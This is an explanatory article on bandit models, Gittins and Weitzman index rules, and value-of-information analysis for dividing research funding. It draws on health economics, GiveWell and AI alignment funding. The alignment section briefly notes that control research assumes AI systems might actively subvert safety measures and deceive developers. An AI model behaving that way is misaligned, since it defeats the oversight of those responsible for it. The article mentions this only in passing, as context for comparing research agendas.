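# Explore–exploit and value-of-information models for allocating research effort

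## The problem of dividing research effort between agendas

Explore–exploit models are mathematical models of the choice between using the option that looks best so far and spending effort to find out whether another is better. Value-of-information analysis, a related method, quantifies what someone gains by learning a fact before making a decision. Statisticians first studied the explore–exploit choice in the 1930s, for medical trials, but it also arises in research. A funder, a laboratory or a single researcher has limited money and time to divide between research agendas, which are lines of research with their own questions and methods that can take years of work. Some agendas have visible returns, while others might be worth far more or nothing at all, and nobody can tell which without working on them.

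### Two agendas and ten years

Suppose a funder can pay for one unit of research a year. Agenda A is worth 1 per unit. Agenda B has a 20% chance of being worth 4 per unit and an 80% chance of being worth nothing, so on average it is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A funder who has only one year and cares about the average payoff should choose A.

The answer changes if the funder can choose again each year. Suppose the funder has ten years, and one year of work on B shows for certain whether it is good. The funder could start with B. If B is good, the funder stays with it and collects 4 a year, for a total of 40. If B is worthless, the first year produces nothing and the other nine go to A, for a total of 9. The average is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 9 = 15.2, compared with 10 for A alone.

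| Plan | Total if B is good | Total if B is worthless | Average total | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for ten years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| B for ten years | 40 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B for one year, then the better agenda | 40 | 9 | 15.2 | 0.8 |

Starting with B lowers the funder's expected return in the first year by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8. It also gives a 20% chance of returning 3 more than A in each of the next nine years, which adds 5.4 on average. B will most likely fail, but trying it is worthwhile because the funder can give up on it after a year. A funder who had to commit to B for all ten years would do worse on average than with A.

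Regret, shown in the last column of the table, is how much less the funder collects than if it had always chosen the best option. With perfect foresight, the funder would collect 40 if B were good and 10 if it were not, an average of 16. Funding only A yields 6 less than that average, and the one-year trial yields 0.8 less.

Theorists call an option such as A or B an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A multi-armed bandit is a model in which someone repeatedly chooses among arms of unknown quality and learns only about the arms chosen. Exploration is effort spent mainly to learn how good an arm is, or to find new ones. Exploitation is effort spent on the arm that looks best on current evidence. The first year on B is exploration, although it also earns 4 if B is good.

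The value of exploration depends on the horizon, which is the time or effort left in which to use what is learned. In the last year, the funder has no further use for lessons about B, so A is again the better choice. Discounting has a similar effect. A discount factor is the weight given to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. With a factor of 0.9 and no final year, A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A good B is worth 40, and one year of a bad B followed by A forever is worth 9. These totals are the same as for ten undiscounted years, so the funder should again try B first.

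### Learning from an imperfect result

A year of research seldom settles whether an agenda will work. Suppose a year's work on B produces either an encouraging or a discouraging result. The result is encouraging 80% of the time if B is good, but luck or a misleading experiment also makes it encouraging 20% of the time if B is worthless.

The probability that the funder gives B before the result is the prior, here 20%. The probability afterwards is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it. Out of 100 agendas like B, 20 are good, and 16 of those produce an encouraging result. The other 80 are worthless, and 16 of those produce one too. An encouraging result therefore comes from a good agenda half the time:

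P(good | encouraging) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

After an encouraging result, B is worth 2 per unit on average, twice as much as A. After a discouraging result, the probability that B is good is 4 in 68, or about 6%, and B is worth about 0.24. B is worth more than A when that probability is above 25%, because at 25% B is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as A.

Before the year begins, the funder cannot expect the evidence to favour B, because the 32% chance of ending at 50% and the 68% chance of ending at about 6% average out to the original 20%. The funder gains by being able to act differently in the two cases.

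A lack of evidence can count in an option's favour. *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides by Weber, compares two drugs. The first has cured two patients and failed three, and the second has cured six and failed seven. If every cure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the estimated rates are now 43% and 47%. Yet with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy gives the next patient the first drug. Only five patients have taken it, so its true rate could still turn out to be much higher, and doctors could then give it to many later patients.

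### From medical trials to chemical research

William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, posed the two-treatment version of the problem in 1933. A standard trial divides patients equally between treatments and leaves the analysis until the end, so half the patients receive the worse treatment. Thompson saw no good objection to letting the data guide treatment earlier, "however meagre" they were, as Jacko recounts in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019).

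Almost twenty years later, the mathematician Herbert Robbins took up the same problem, apparently unaware of Thompson's work. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), he imagined a player with two coins of unknown bias who earns a dollar for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can earn up to 50 cents less per toss, on average, than someone who knows which coin is better. If the player instead keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail, the shortfall is at most about 17 cents per toss in the long run. Robbins called this shortfall a loss due to ignorance of the true state of affairs, an early form of regret.

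Robbins also found a way to reduce the long-run loss per toss to zero. The player tosses each coin at preset times that become increasingly rare, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average so far. Exploration takes up a shrinking share of the tosses but never stops completely, because otherwise an early run of bad luck could make the player abandon the better coin for good.

Jacko traces the term "two-armed bandit" to a 1956 paper by Bradt and colleagues. Neither Thompson nor Robbins wrote of arms or bandits. By 1956 the problem already had a reputation for difficulty. The statistician Peter Whittle later told the story that it had so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

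John Gittins came to the bandit problem through research management. His 1968 doctoral thesis was about the best allocation of resources in chemical research, and his later work on planning research and development concentrated on pharmaceuticals. In 1974 he and Jones published the result for which he is best known, that under certain conditions the best policy is to calculate one number for each arm separately, now called the Gittins index, and always work on the arm with the highest index. Research is still a standard illustration of this result. Weber, for example, describes a mathematician dividing time among favourite open problems.

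These traditions evaluate policies against different goals. Gittins and his successors mostly maximize discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, so the value of learning depends on the discount factor. Donald Berry's 1972 work began a school that mostly maximizes successes over a limited number of trials, so the value of learning depends on how many trials there are. Jacko describes Robbins's followers as concerned first with eventually identifying the better arm, and second with the losses incurred in doing so. A funder with a fixed budget and a closing date is closer to Berry's setting than to the other two.

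### Alignment research as a decision problem

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI that follows human intent and remains under human oversight. Its funders and researchers face the choice between A and B many times over. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to the end of November 2025, sorts the field's work into about 70 research agendas. The boundaries between them are loose, because the review counts work as one agenda if it has similar methods or similar aims, or if its leaders and collaborators form a recognisable group (*Methodology* page).

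Effort is spread very unevenly across the listed agendas. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means improving a model by repeatedly correcting its outputs. Most of the industry funds this work. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has between 10 and 50 staff.

Iterative alignment partly resembles agenda A, since developers can see quite soon whether a model's outputs improve. How much that improvement is worth for far more capable systems depends on assumptions that Arb Research sets out, for instance that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that models will not easily deceive their developers at the first attempt. Other agendas assume the opposite. AI control researchers, for example, look for ways to get useful work out of systems that are actively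 trying to subvert safety measures. The review labels control as aimed at the "worst case", unlearning at a "pessimistic" one and a group of miscellaneous tests of model behaviour at an "average" one.

These labels are the reviewers' best guesses, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They also say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", so an agenda of the B kind that has not yet led to a paper could easily be missing from the list.

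The labels do show that the field's agendas rest on different beliefs about how hard alignment is. Company leaders disagree just as widely. In the review's comparison of five large AI companies, the leaders' stated probability of an AI catastrophe ranges from about 0% to 25%, and their dates for the full automation of AI research range from mid-2027 to 2035. Five companies are not a representative sample of expert opinion, but much smaller differences can reverse a funding decision. Given the same evidence, a funder who gives B a 20% chance of success values it at 0.8 and prefers A, while a colleague who gives it 30% values it at 1.2 and prefers B.

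Researchers sometimes move effort away from an agenda when its results are disappointing. Arb Research's list of 2025 outputs includes an update from a Google DeepMind team on sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out interpretable features inside a neural network. The team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave the work a lower priority.

Several bodies decide where the money goes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and usually finds its grants through its own research. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, by contrast, twelve part-time recommenders helped two donors distribute about $63 million across 115 grants.

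Governments and AI companies also fund research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants. The project has £27 million from public, philanthropic and industry backers, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, which says it has no influence over the selection. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

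Public data do not make clear whether this money follows the research or leads it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds a large mismatch between the two. Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, attracted about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own interpretability teams, whose salaries are not counted as grants. The analysis also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the data look incomplete here too. The itemised grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026 total about $335 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone.

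Even a funder who is confident about which agenda is best cannot simply assign researchers to it. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on managing researchers: "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything."

### What the basic model takes for granted

Anyone who applies the basic bandit model to a field like this accepts several simplifications:

- The list of arms stays the same from beginning to end.
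- The arms are independent, so work on one teaches nothing about another.
- An arm does not change while nobody is working on it. Weber describes such an arm as frozen.
- Each payoff arrives before the next choice, and the person choosing can see it. In Jacko's version, doctors learn how one patient responded before they treat the next.
- One decision-maker controls all the effort and wants the largest total payoff.

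Specialists have known for decades that research does not fit Gittins's original framework well. *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995) names several features that the framework leaves out. Some tasks must come before others, tasks influence one another, a manager may be able to stop or invest more, and a project can succeed without completing every task. The paper proposes approximate rules based on the Gittins index for models with all of these features, and reports that the rules perform very well. A model can therefore be useful despite a false assumption, but each such assumption needs to be tested separately against how research works.

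## Value of information: what a pilot study is worth before a large commitment

Before starting a research agenda at full scale, a funder can often pay for a pilot, a small study that gives some evidence of whether the larger effort would succeed. The pilot takes money and time, so the funder needs to know what its result would be worth.

A pilot result has value for a funding decision only if it could change that decision. If the funder would choose agenda A whatever the pilot found, it should not pay for the pilot, however interesting the findings might be.

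### The value of perfect information

Without further evidence, a funder who gives agenda B a 20% chance of success chooses A, which is worth 1 per unit of effort. Suppose the funder could find out for certain whether B is good before choosing. It would choose B in the 20% of cases where B is good, and A in the other 80%. The average would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 per unit. The gain of 0.6 is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. The general formula is:

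EVPI = E_θ[max_d V(d, θ)] − max_d E_θ[V(d, θ)]

Here θ stands for the unknown facts, d for an available option, and V(d, θ) for the value of that option if those facts hold. E is an average over the possible values of θ. The left term is the value the funder expects if it learns the facts before choosing, and the right term is the value it expects if it chooses on present evidence.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is an upper limit on the value of any study, because no study can provide more than perfect information (*Value of Information*, 2017). A funder can therefore reject a proposal that costs more than the EVPI without assessing how well the study would work.

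EVPI is highest when the options look about equally good. A and B have the same expected value when B has a 25% chance of success, and EVPI is then 0.75. It falls to 0.3 if the chance is 10%, and to 0.1 if the chance is 90%. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington et al., 2005) reports the same pattern for medical treatments. If a treatment is clearly better value than the alternatives, more research on it is worth little, even if doctors are unsure exactly how well it works.

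A funder can also ask what it would gain by settling one question and leaving the rest open. Suppose B succeeds only if its method works, which has a 40% chance, and if the problem it addresses turns out to matter, which has an independent 50% chance. If the funder learned that the method works, B would be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the funder would switch to it. Finding out about the method alone is therefore worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 0.4 per unit. Finding out only whether the problem matters is worth 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.3. These figures are expected values of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. With φ for the fact in question, the formula is:

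EVPPI(φ) = E_φ[max_d E_θ|φ[V(d, θ)]] − max_d E_θ[V(d, θ)]

The two values add up to 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 for knowing everything. Either piece of good news is enough to move the funder to B, so the sum counts that move twice when both arrive. The funder should therefore not value a research programme by adding up the values of its separate questions.

### The value of a pilot

Pilots give imperfect information. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the expected gain from one particular study with results y:

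EVSI = E_y[max_d E_θ|y[V(d, θ)]] − max_d E_θ[V(d, θ)]

Suppose a pilot of B is positive 70% of the time if B is good and 10% of the time if B is worthless. The chance of a positive result is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%. After a positive result, the probability that B is good is 0.14 / 0.22, or about 64%, and B is worth about 2.55 per unit. After a negative result, the probability is about 8%, B is worth about 0.3, and the funder stays with A. The funder's expected value with the pilot is 0.22 × 2.55 + 0.78 × 1 = 1.34 per unit, so EVSI is 0.34 per unit, a little more than half the value of perfect information.

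For these two agendas, acting on the pilot changes the average value by 0.6h − 0.8f, where h is the chance of a positive result when B is good and f is the chance of one when B is worthless. The 0.6 is the 20% chance that B is good times the gain of 3 per unit from a correct positive result, and the 0.8 is the 80% chance that B is worthless times the loss of 1 per unit from a false one.

False positives therefore do slightly more harm than missed successes. A study that comes out positive for 80% of good agendas and 20% of worthless ones is worth 0.32, less than the pilot, although it finds more of the good agendas. If the figures were 60% and 50%, a positive result would raise the probability that B is good from 20% to only 23%, still below the 25% at which the funder would switch, so the study would be worth nothing.

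People who disagree about which agenda to fund can still agree on the value of a pilot. A colleague who gives B a 30% chance of success prefers B, and the pilot is useful to them because a negative result would make them switch to A. Its expected value of sample information (EVSI) for this colleague is 0.36, almost the same as for the funder who prefers A.

### Cost and size

The expected net benefit of sampling is the value of a study less its cost:

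Expected net benefit of sampling = EVSI − cost of the study

EVSI here has to cover all the effort that the decision affects. Suppose the pilot uses 10 units out of a total of N and produces nothing except information. The funder then has N − 10 units left, each worth 1.34 on average. Without the pilot, it would have N units worth 1 each. The net benefit is:

(N − 10) × 1.34 − N = 0.34N − 13.4

The expected gain from the pilot is positive only when N is more than about 39. A funder with 30 units should fund A without a pilot, while a funder with 100 can expect to gain 20.6 from running one. If the pilot work itself earned B's average of 0.8 per unit, the break-even point would fall to about 16 units.

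A larger pilot gives better evidence but leaves less effort to apply it to. The table compares the 10-unit pilot with a quicker and a more thorough one.

| Pilot | Cost in units | Positive if B is good | Positive if B is worthless | EVSI per unit | Net benefit, 40 units in total | Net benefit, 100 units | Net benefit, 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 | 60% | 20% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 74.0 |
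| Standard | 10 | 70% | 10% | 0.34 | 0.2 | 20.6 | 122.6 |
| Thorough | 30 | 90% | 5% | 0.50 | −25.0 | 5.0 | 155.0 |

The thorough pilot gives the best evidence at every scale, but it is the best choice only for the funder with 400 units. For the funder with 40 units, even the standard pilot is worth barely more than the units it uses.

### How health economists value a trial

Value-of-information methods are most developed in health economics, where analysts use them to assess whether a clinical trial is worth its cost. Analysts first model the treatment decision, including the available treatments, the likely outcomes for patients under each, and the cost of each. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A treatment's net benefit in money is its QALYs multiplied by the amount a health system will pay for one, minus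 its cost.

Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so analysts assign probabilities to the possible values of each one. A computer then draws a value for every input, calculates the net benefit of each treatment, and repeats this thousands of times. Each set of values represents one way the facts could turn out. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) per patient is the average net benefit from choosing the best treatment for each set, minus the average net benefit of the single treatment that does best across all sets.

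To find the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for a proposed trial, analysts also need to know how its results would change their estimates. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026) use regression for this in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*. They draw 5,000 sets of model inputs and simulate the trial results each set would produce. They then fit a curve that predicts each treatment's net benefit from the trial's summary result. These predictions approximate the net benefit a decision-maker would expect after seeing the trial's results. For each simulated result, they choose the treatment with the highest predicted net benefit, then average those net benefits across all the simulations. Subtracting the expected net benefit of the best choice without the trial gives the EVSI.

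Analysts multiply that per-patient figure by the number of patients who will face the decision while the result stays relevant, then subtract the cost of the trial. Suppose a trial would improve decisions by an average of £50 per patient, and 4,000 patients a year face the decision. Over ten years, discounted at 3% a year, the benefit is about £1.7 million. If the trial takes four years to report, only patients in the last six years benefit, and the total falls to about £960,000. A trial costing £1.2 million would therefore be worth running if it reported immediately, but not if it took four years.

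Estimates like these often assume that the trial goes to plan. In one of Benetti and colleagues' examples, a trial of chemotherapy side effects has 1,000 patients, and half the outcomes go missing in a way that depends on the patients' age and other illnesses. The usual remedy is to recruit 2,000 patients, but Benetti and colleagues estimated that it would take about 2,450 to be as informative as the planned trial with complete data. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (Benetti, Baio and Heath, 2026) covers studies that do not assign treatments at random, so treated and untreated patients differ from the start. Statistical adjustment did not fully restore the value of a randomised trial, and the loss grew as the groups became less alike.

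### Whether the estimates changed what health bodies funded

The ten largest public and philanthropic funders of health research spent $37.1 billion in 2013, according to *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*. Minelli and Baio (2015) wrote in *Value of Information* that funders still set priorities mostly by consensus among experts and other interested parties, and rarely assessed value for money formally.

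British health economists had already tried to introduce such an assessment in the National Health Service's research programme. For *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) analysed topics that the programme's panels were considering in 2002 and 2003, including screening for an eye disease and manual therapy for asthma. Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks, which was fast enough for the programme's timetable. The panels reportedly found the results interesting and potentially useful, but these did not affect their decisions. Some members were unfamiliar with the method, and some questioned the quality and relevance of the models.

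A second British pilot produced estimates for NICE, the body that advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to use. Claxton and colleagues reanalysed six of its past appraisals and found that EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for a method of cervical screening to £865 million for drugs to prevent further strokes. A range this wide would help a funder set priorities even if each figure were only roughly right.

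The analysis also showed which questions mattered within a topic. For influenza drugs, EVPI was £66.7 million. Better evidence on patients' quality of life during the illness accounted for £44.3 million, while further trials of how well the drug oseltamivir relieved symptoms were worth only £0.43 million. A survey of patients would therefore have been far more useful than more of these trials.

These estimates can be fragile, however. In the study of eye-disease screening, different assumptions about when patients would see a specialist changed the estimated value of information for one group from £6.3 million to £30.5 million, but the recommended policy stayed the same. A model may therefore be good enough for choosing a treatment but not for estimating the value of further research.

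*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a later test of the method at SWOG, a cancer-trials network sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. Between February 2015 and December 2016, the team estimated the value of nine proposed trials, with results ranging from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. Members of SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, read the estimate and then scored the proposal again.

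The committee changed its average score for eight of the nine proposals but did not reverse any decision to approve or reject. Seven of the eight scores got worse, including two for proposals with positive estimates. The proposal with the highest estimate, a 600-patient trial in cancers of unknown origin, started with the worst score and kept it. Carlson and colleagues found no significant link between the size of an estimate and the size of the change in score. No group scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates, so some of the changes may have come from reviewing the proposals a second time.

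Some of SWOG's estimates were negative, although EVSI as defined above can never fall below zero, because a decision-maker can always ignore a result. The main estimates included the price of treatment, and many of the drugs cost more than their expected benefits were worth at $150,000 per QALY. The negative figures therefore seem to assume that doctors would adopt a drug that worked even if it was poor value by the analysts' own measure. Researchers complained that they were being penalized for prices they did not control, so the analysts added a version without treatment costs. Others said that trials in rare cancers were bound to score badly, so the analysts also showed the value per patient.

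In a survey at the end, 42% of the committee members who responded supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. Carlson and colleagues conclude that the main barriers are cultural rather than technical. That may understate the technical barriers, since SWOG's experts struggled to say how uncertain they were about the treatments, so the analysts had to survey whole disease committees or use records of how often past SWOG trials had met their goals.

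Other accounts of slow uptake mention difficulties with the measures themselves. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) notes that value-of-information measures are hard to interpret because they have no natural maximum, and that EVPPI takes a lot of computing. Analysts also often omit the measures that would help a funder most, EVSI and the net benefit of sampling, which a funder can use to compare study designs. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a 2026 systematic review, found no study in its field that reported either.

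The National Health Care Institute in the Netherlands, which assesses health technologies, was the first agency of its kind in the world to require value-of-information analysis in its guidelines, according to ISPOR's *Value of Information Analysis*. The requirement covers the evidence behind the institute's assessments and does not oblige research funders to follow the result.

Trial Forge, an initiative to make clinical trials more efficient, offers a more modest use. Its 2026 guidance, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, helps researchers decide whether a way of recruiting patients deserves further testing. Under the guidance, more research is worthwhile if the strategy could bring in at least 4.71 extra recruits per 1,000 participants. That benchmark is the median for existing recruitment strategies, so half of them pass whatever a new study would cost. Researchers can use it to rank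 the strategies, but not to show that testing any of them is worth the money.

### GiveWell's calculation

GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donations to those it considers most cost-effective, links studies to later spending more closely than the health bodies do. It spends around $10 million a year on new randomised trials, and Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) describe value of information as one factor in choosing them.

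The slides for Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* give the example of a $2 million trial. GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness in multiples of the benefit of giving cash to very poor households. A positive result, which has an estimated 30% chance, would move $10 million a year for ten years from programmes worth 10 times cash to one worth 11 times cash. Before discounting, the expected gain equals the benefit of giving away $10 million × 10 years × 1 × 0.3 = $30 million in cash. Discounting reduces this to about $24 million, so the trial is worth about 12 times cash, a little more than the programmes the money would otherwise support.

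The trial beats the alternative only narrowly. If the chance of a positive result were 20%, the trial would be worth only about 8 times cash. Even at 30%, it has to influence about $8 million a year to match the alternative, which over ten years is roughly 40 times the cost of the trial. The pilot of agenda B needed a total budget of only four times its own cost, because a good B is worth four times as much as A. In GiveWell's example, the better programme is only 10% better than the alternative, so the study has to influence much more money.

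Results from two trials changed GiveWell's spending. It gave $4 million for a trial of New Incentives, a charity that pays parents in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. The trial covered 167 clinics and found an effect on full vaccination 1.7 times as large as GiveWell's previous estimate. More than $100 million in further grants followed. GiveWell also put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, a programme to help people migrate for seasonal work. Earlier trials had found that it raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. The new trial found no effect in 2017 and a rise of 12 points in 2018. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved, and GiveWell withheld about $5 million a year that it would probably have spent.

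GiveWell chose these examples to show that research can matter, so we cannot tell from them how many of its trials changed nothing. They do suggest that the method has worked better at GiveWell than at SWOG partly because GiveWell both pays for the study and controls the grants that depend on it. SWOG's committee can only recommend trials, and individual doctors decide what to do with the results.

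The practice has grown. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, totaling about $39 million, specifically to gather information for later decisions, according to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*. Some funded research on narrow questions, such as a survey in six Indian cities that measured how much iron-fortified flour people ate. GiveWell used the result in deciding to renew a grant to the charity behind the flour.

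Even a funder that values evidence can gain little from learning more about a charity. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimates that GiveWell would gain very little from knowing exactly how cost-effective GiveDirectly's cash transfers are. If GiveWell's other programmes are around ten times as cost-effective as cash, only an extraordinary finding about cash would change where the money goes.

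GiveWell's calculation is also much simpler than the health economists' simulations, because it reduces everything the trial might find to a single probability of a positive result. Critics quoted in GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argue that, without a range for each input, GiveWell may overlook the questions that most deserve research.

### Which of these inputs alignment has

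*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that these methods apply to any problem framed as a decision under uncertainty. Health economists can rely on an agreed unit of benefit, a defined treatment decision, a countable population of patients and a record of past trials, but funders of AI alignment have these only in part.

The most obvious gap is that alignment has no accepted unit of benefit like the QALY, which lets a health funder compare a cancer trial with an influenza survey. If an agenda would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, that is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points on the highest of the AI company leaders' estimates and almost nothing on the lowest. A funder comparing A with B needs to know only how many times better a good B would be, but people who disagree about the risk may disagree about that too. Funders could follow Trial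 Forge and use a narrower measure, though it might turn out to be a weak proxy for safety.

Alignment funders can define the decision more easily. An organisation that has to renew or close a programme can write down beforehand what result would change its mind. Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders was a decision of this kind. The field has no single decision-maker, so a pilot result that would change one funder's decision may not affect the others.

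For an alignment funder, the amount of later work that the result would redirect takes the place of the population of patients. With the figures used for agenda B, a £250,000 pilot is worth funding only if the total budget, including the pilot, is at least about £1 million. That is the upper end of what projects typically receive from the UK's Alignment Project. A pilot this large therefore makes little sense before a single ordinary grant, but it could make sense before a programme of several. Its value also depends on the horizon, which fast progress in AI could shorten.

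Past results are even scarcer, because alignment is a young field and few of its agendas have run long enough to show how often an encouraging pilot leads to success. SWOG's analysts, by contrast, could use decades of trials when experts could not state their uncertainty. Similarly, Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* notes that in emerging fields generally, the direct effects of a grant may come years later and be hard to trace to any one project. Staff at Coefficient Giving often run such calculations with both optimistic and pessimistic inputs, and treat them as only one part of a decision.

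A funder without reliable inputs can instead work out how inaccurate a pilot could be and still be worth running. Suppose the funder has 100 units of effort in total, and the pilot uses 10 and detects 70% of good agendas. The pilot is worth running as long as fewer than about 38% of worthless agendas also produce a positive result. If half of them did, the funder would lose about 8 units on average by running it. The funder therefore needs to judge only whether this error rate is likely to be well below 38%, without knowing it exactly.

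## Index rules: which agenda to try first and when to stop

A funder with several unproven agendas has to choose which one to investigate first and, after each result, whether to continue. In two well-known models, the funder can make the best choice by calculating an index for each agenda separately, as Gittins and Jones did for bandit arms, and picking the agenda with the highest index. In other models, the best choice could depend on everything the funder knows about all the agendas together.

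### Weitzman's model of costly search

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a set of closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. The searcher knows the odds for each box in advance. Opening a box costs money and reveals its reward after a delay. The searcher opens the boxes one at a time, in any order, and keeps only the best reward found.

Weitzman's index is the reservation price. It is the sure reward, z, that would make the searcher indifferent between accepting it and opening the box:

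c = β × E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z

Here c is the cost of opening the box, x is the unknown reward and β is the discount factor for the delay. The first term on the right is the expected improvement on z, discounted because it comes later. The second is the loss from having to wait for z.

The best policy consists of two rules:

- Selection rule: if the searcher opens another box, it should be the one with the highest reservation price.
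- Stopping rule: the searcher should stop when the best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

A box's reservation price depends only on its own cost, delay and odds. The searcher can therefore rank 50 boxes with 50 short calculations, without working through every possible sequence of results.

### Alpha and omega

Weitzman's example is a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

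| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, with equal chance | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if it is the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |
| Value of the best plan that starts with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |

The department should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer and has a higher average saving. If omega succeeds, the department can stop without paying for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. A department that starts with alpha will stop if it finds 100, because that is above omega's reservation price of 58.0. If it finds only 55, it should develop omega as well.

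Omega's reservation price of 58.0 satisfies the equation above. Discounting at 10% for two periods gives a factor of 0.826, so the expected improvement on 58.0 is worth 0.826 × 0.2 × (240 − 58.0) = 30.1. Waiting costs 0.174 × 58.0 = 10.1, and the difference equals omega's research cost of 20.

Starting with omega gains the department only 0.4, less than 1% of the total, and at a slightly higher interest rate alpha would go first. Omega's advantage is much clearer without interest. For that case, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives reservation prices of 140 for omega and 70 for alpha. Starting with omega is then worth 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

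Only the upper end of a project's possible rewards affects its reservation price. If alpha's poorer outcome were 0 instead of 55, alpha on its own would be worth only 30.5, but its reservation price would still be 55.8. The reason to open a box now is the chance of a reward good enough to end the search, and a reward below the reservation price won't end it, however low it is.

For a project that either succeeds or fails, with no discounting, the reservation price is R − c/p, where R is the value of success, p is its probability and c is the cost of the project. Consider two projects that each cost 10 and have an average payoff of 50. One has a 50% chance of 100, and its reservation price is 80. The other has a 10% chance of 500, and its reservation price is 400, so it should go first. But when every project aims at the same prize, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest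 probability of success per unit of cost, so the rule does not favour long shots as such.

All of this assumes the projects are substitutes. Alpha and omega make the same product, so success with one removes most of the reason to develop the other. But research agendas are often complements. An AI developer could use interpretability tools and control methods together, so success with one would be a weaker reason to stop work on the other.

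### The Gittins index

In Weitzman's model, the searcher collects a reward only at the end. In a bandit model, every period of work can produce a payoff as well as a lesson. The Gittins index covers this case, and Weitzman's reservation price is a special case of it. Weber gives the formula:

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + βr₁ + … + β^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the payoffs in successive periods, and τ is the time at which the funder stops working on the arm. The numerator is the expected discounted payoff up to τ, and the denominator is the expected discounted time spent. The funder can base the decision to stop on anything it has learned by then, and the index uses the stopping rule that gives the highest ratio.

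Agenda A's index is 1 because its payoff is always 1. For agenda B, suppose again that one year of work shows for certain whether it is good, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The best stopping rule is to give up after a year if B is worthless and otherwise to continue forever. B's expected payoff is then 0.2 × 40 = 8. The expected discounted time is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, because the first year is certain and the later years, which total 9 after discounting, follow only if B is good. B's index is therefore 8 / 2.8 ≈ 2.86.

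Weber also describes the index as a fair charge, the most that someone would pay per period for the right to work on an arm, with the freedom to quit at any time. A funder that paid 2.86 a year for B would lose about 2.06 on average in the first year. It would also have a 20% chance of gaining 1.14 in every later year. That chance is worth 2.06 today, so the funder would break even.

Suppose there is also an agenda C, with a 50% chance of being worth 2 per unit and a 50% chance of being worth nothing, which one year of work also settles. C's average is 1, higher than B's 0.8, but its index is only 10 / 5.5 = 1.82, lower than B's 2.86. The funder should therefore try B first, then C if B fails, and A if both fail. This plan is worth 18.4, against 17.9 for the best plan that starts with C. A funder that started with C and found it good should still try B, because B's index is higher than the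 2 a year that C would yield.

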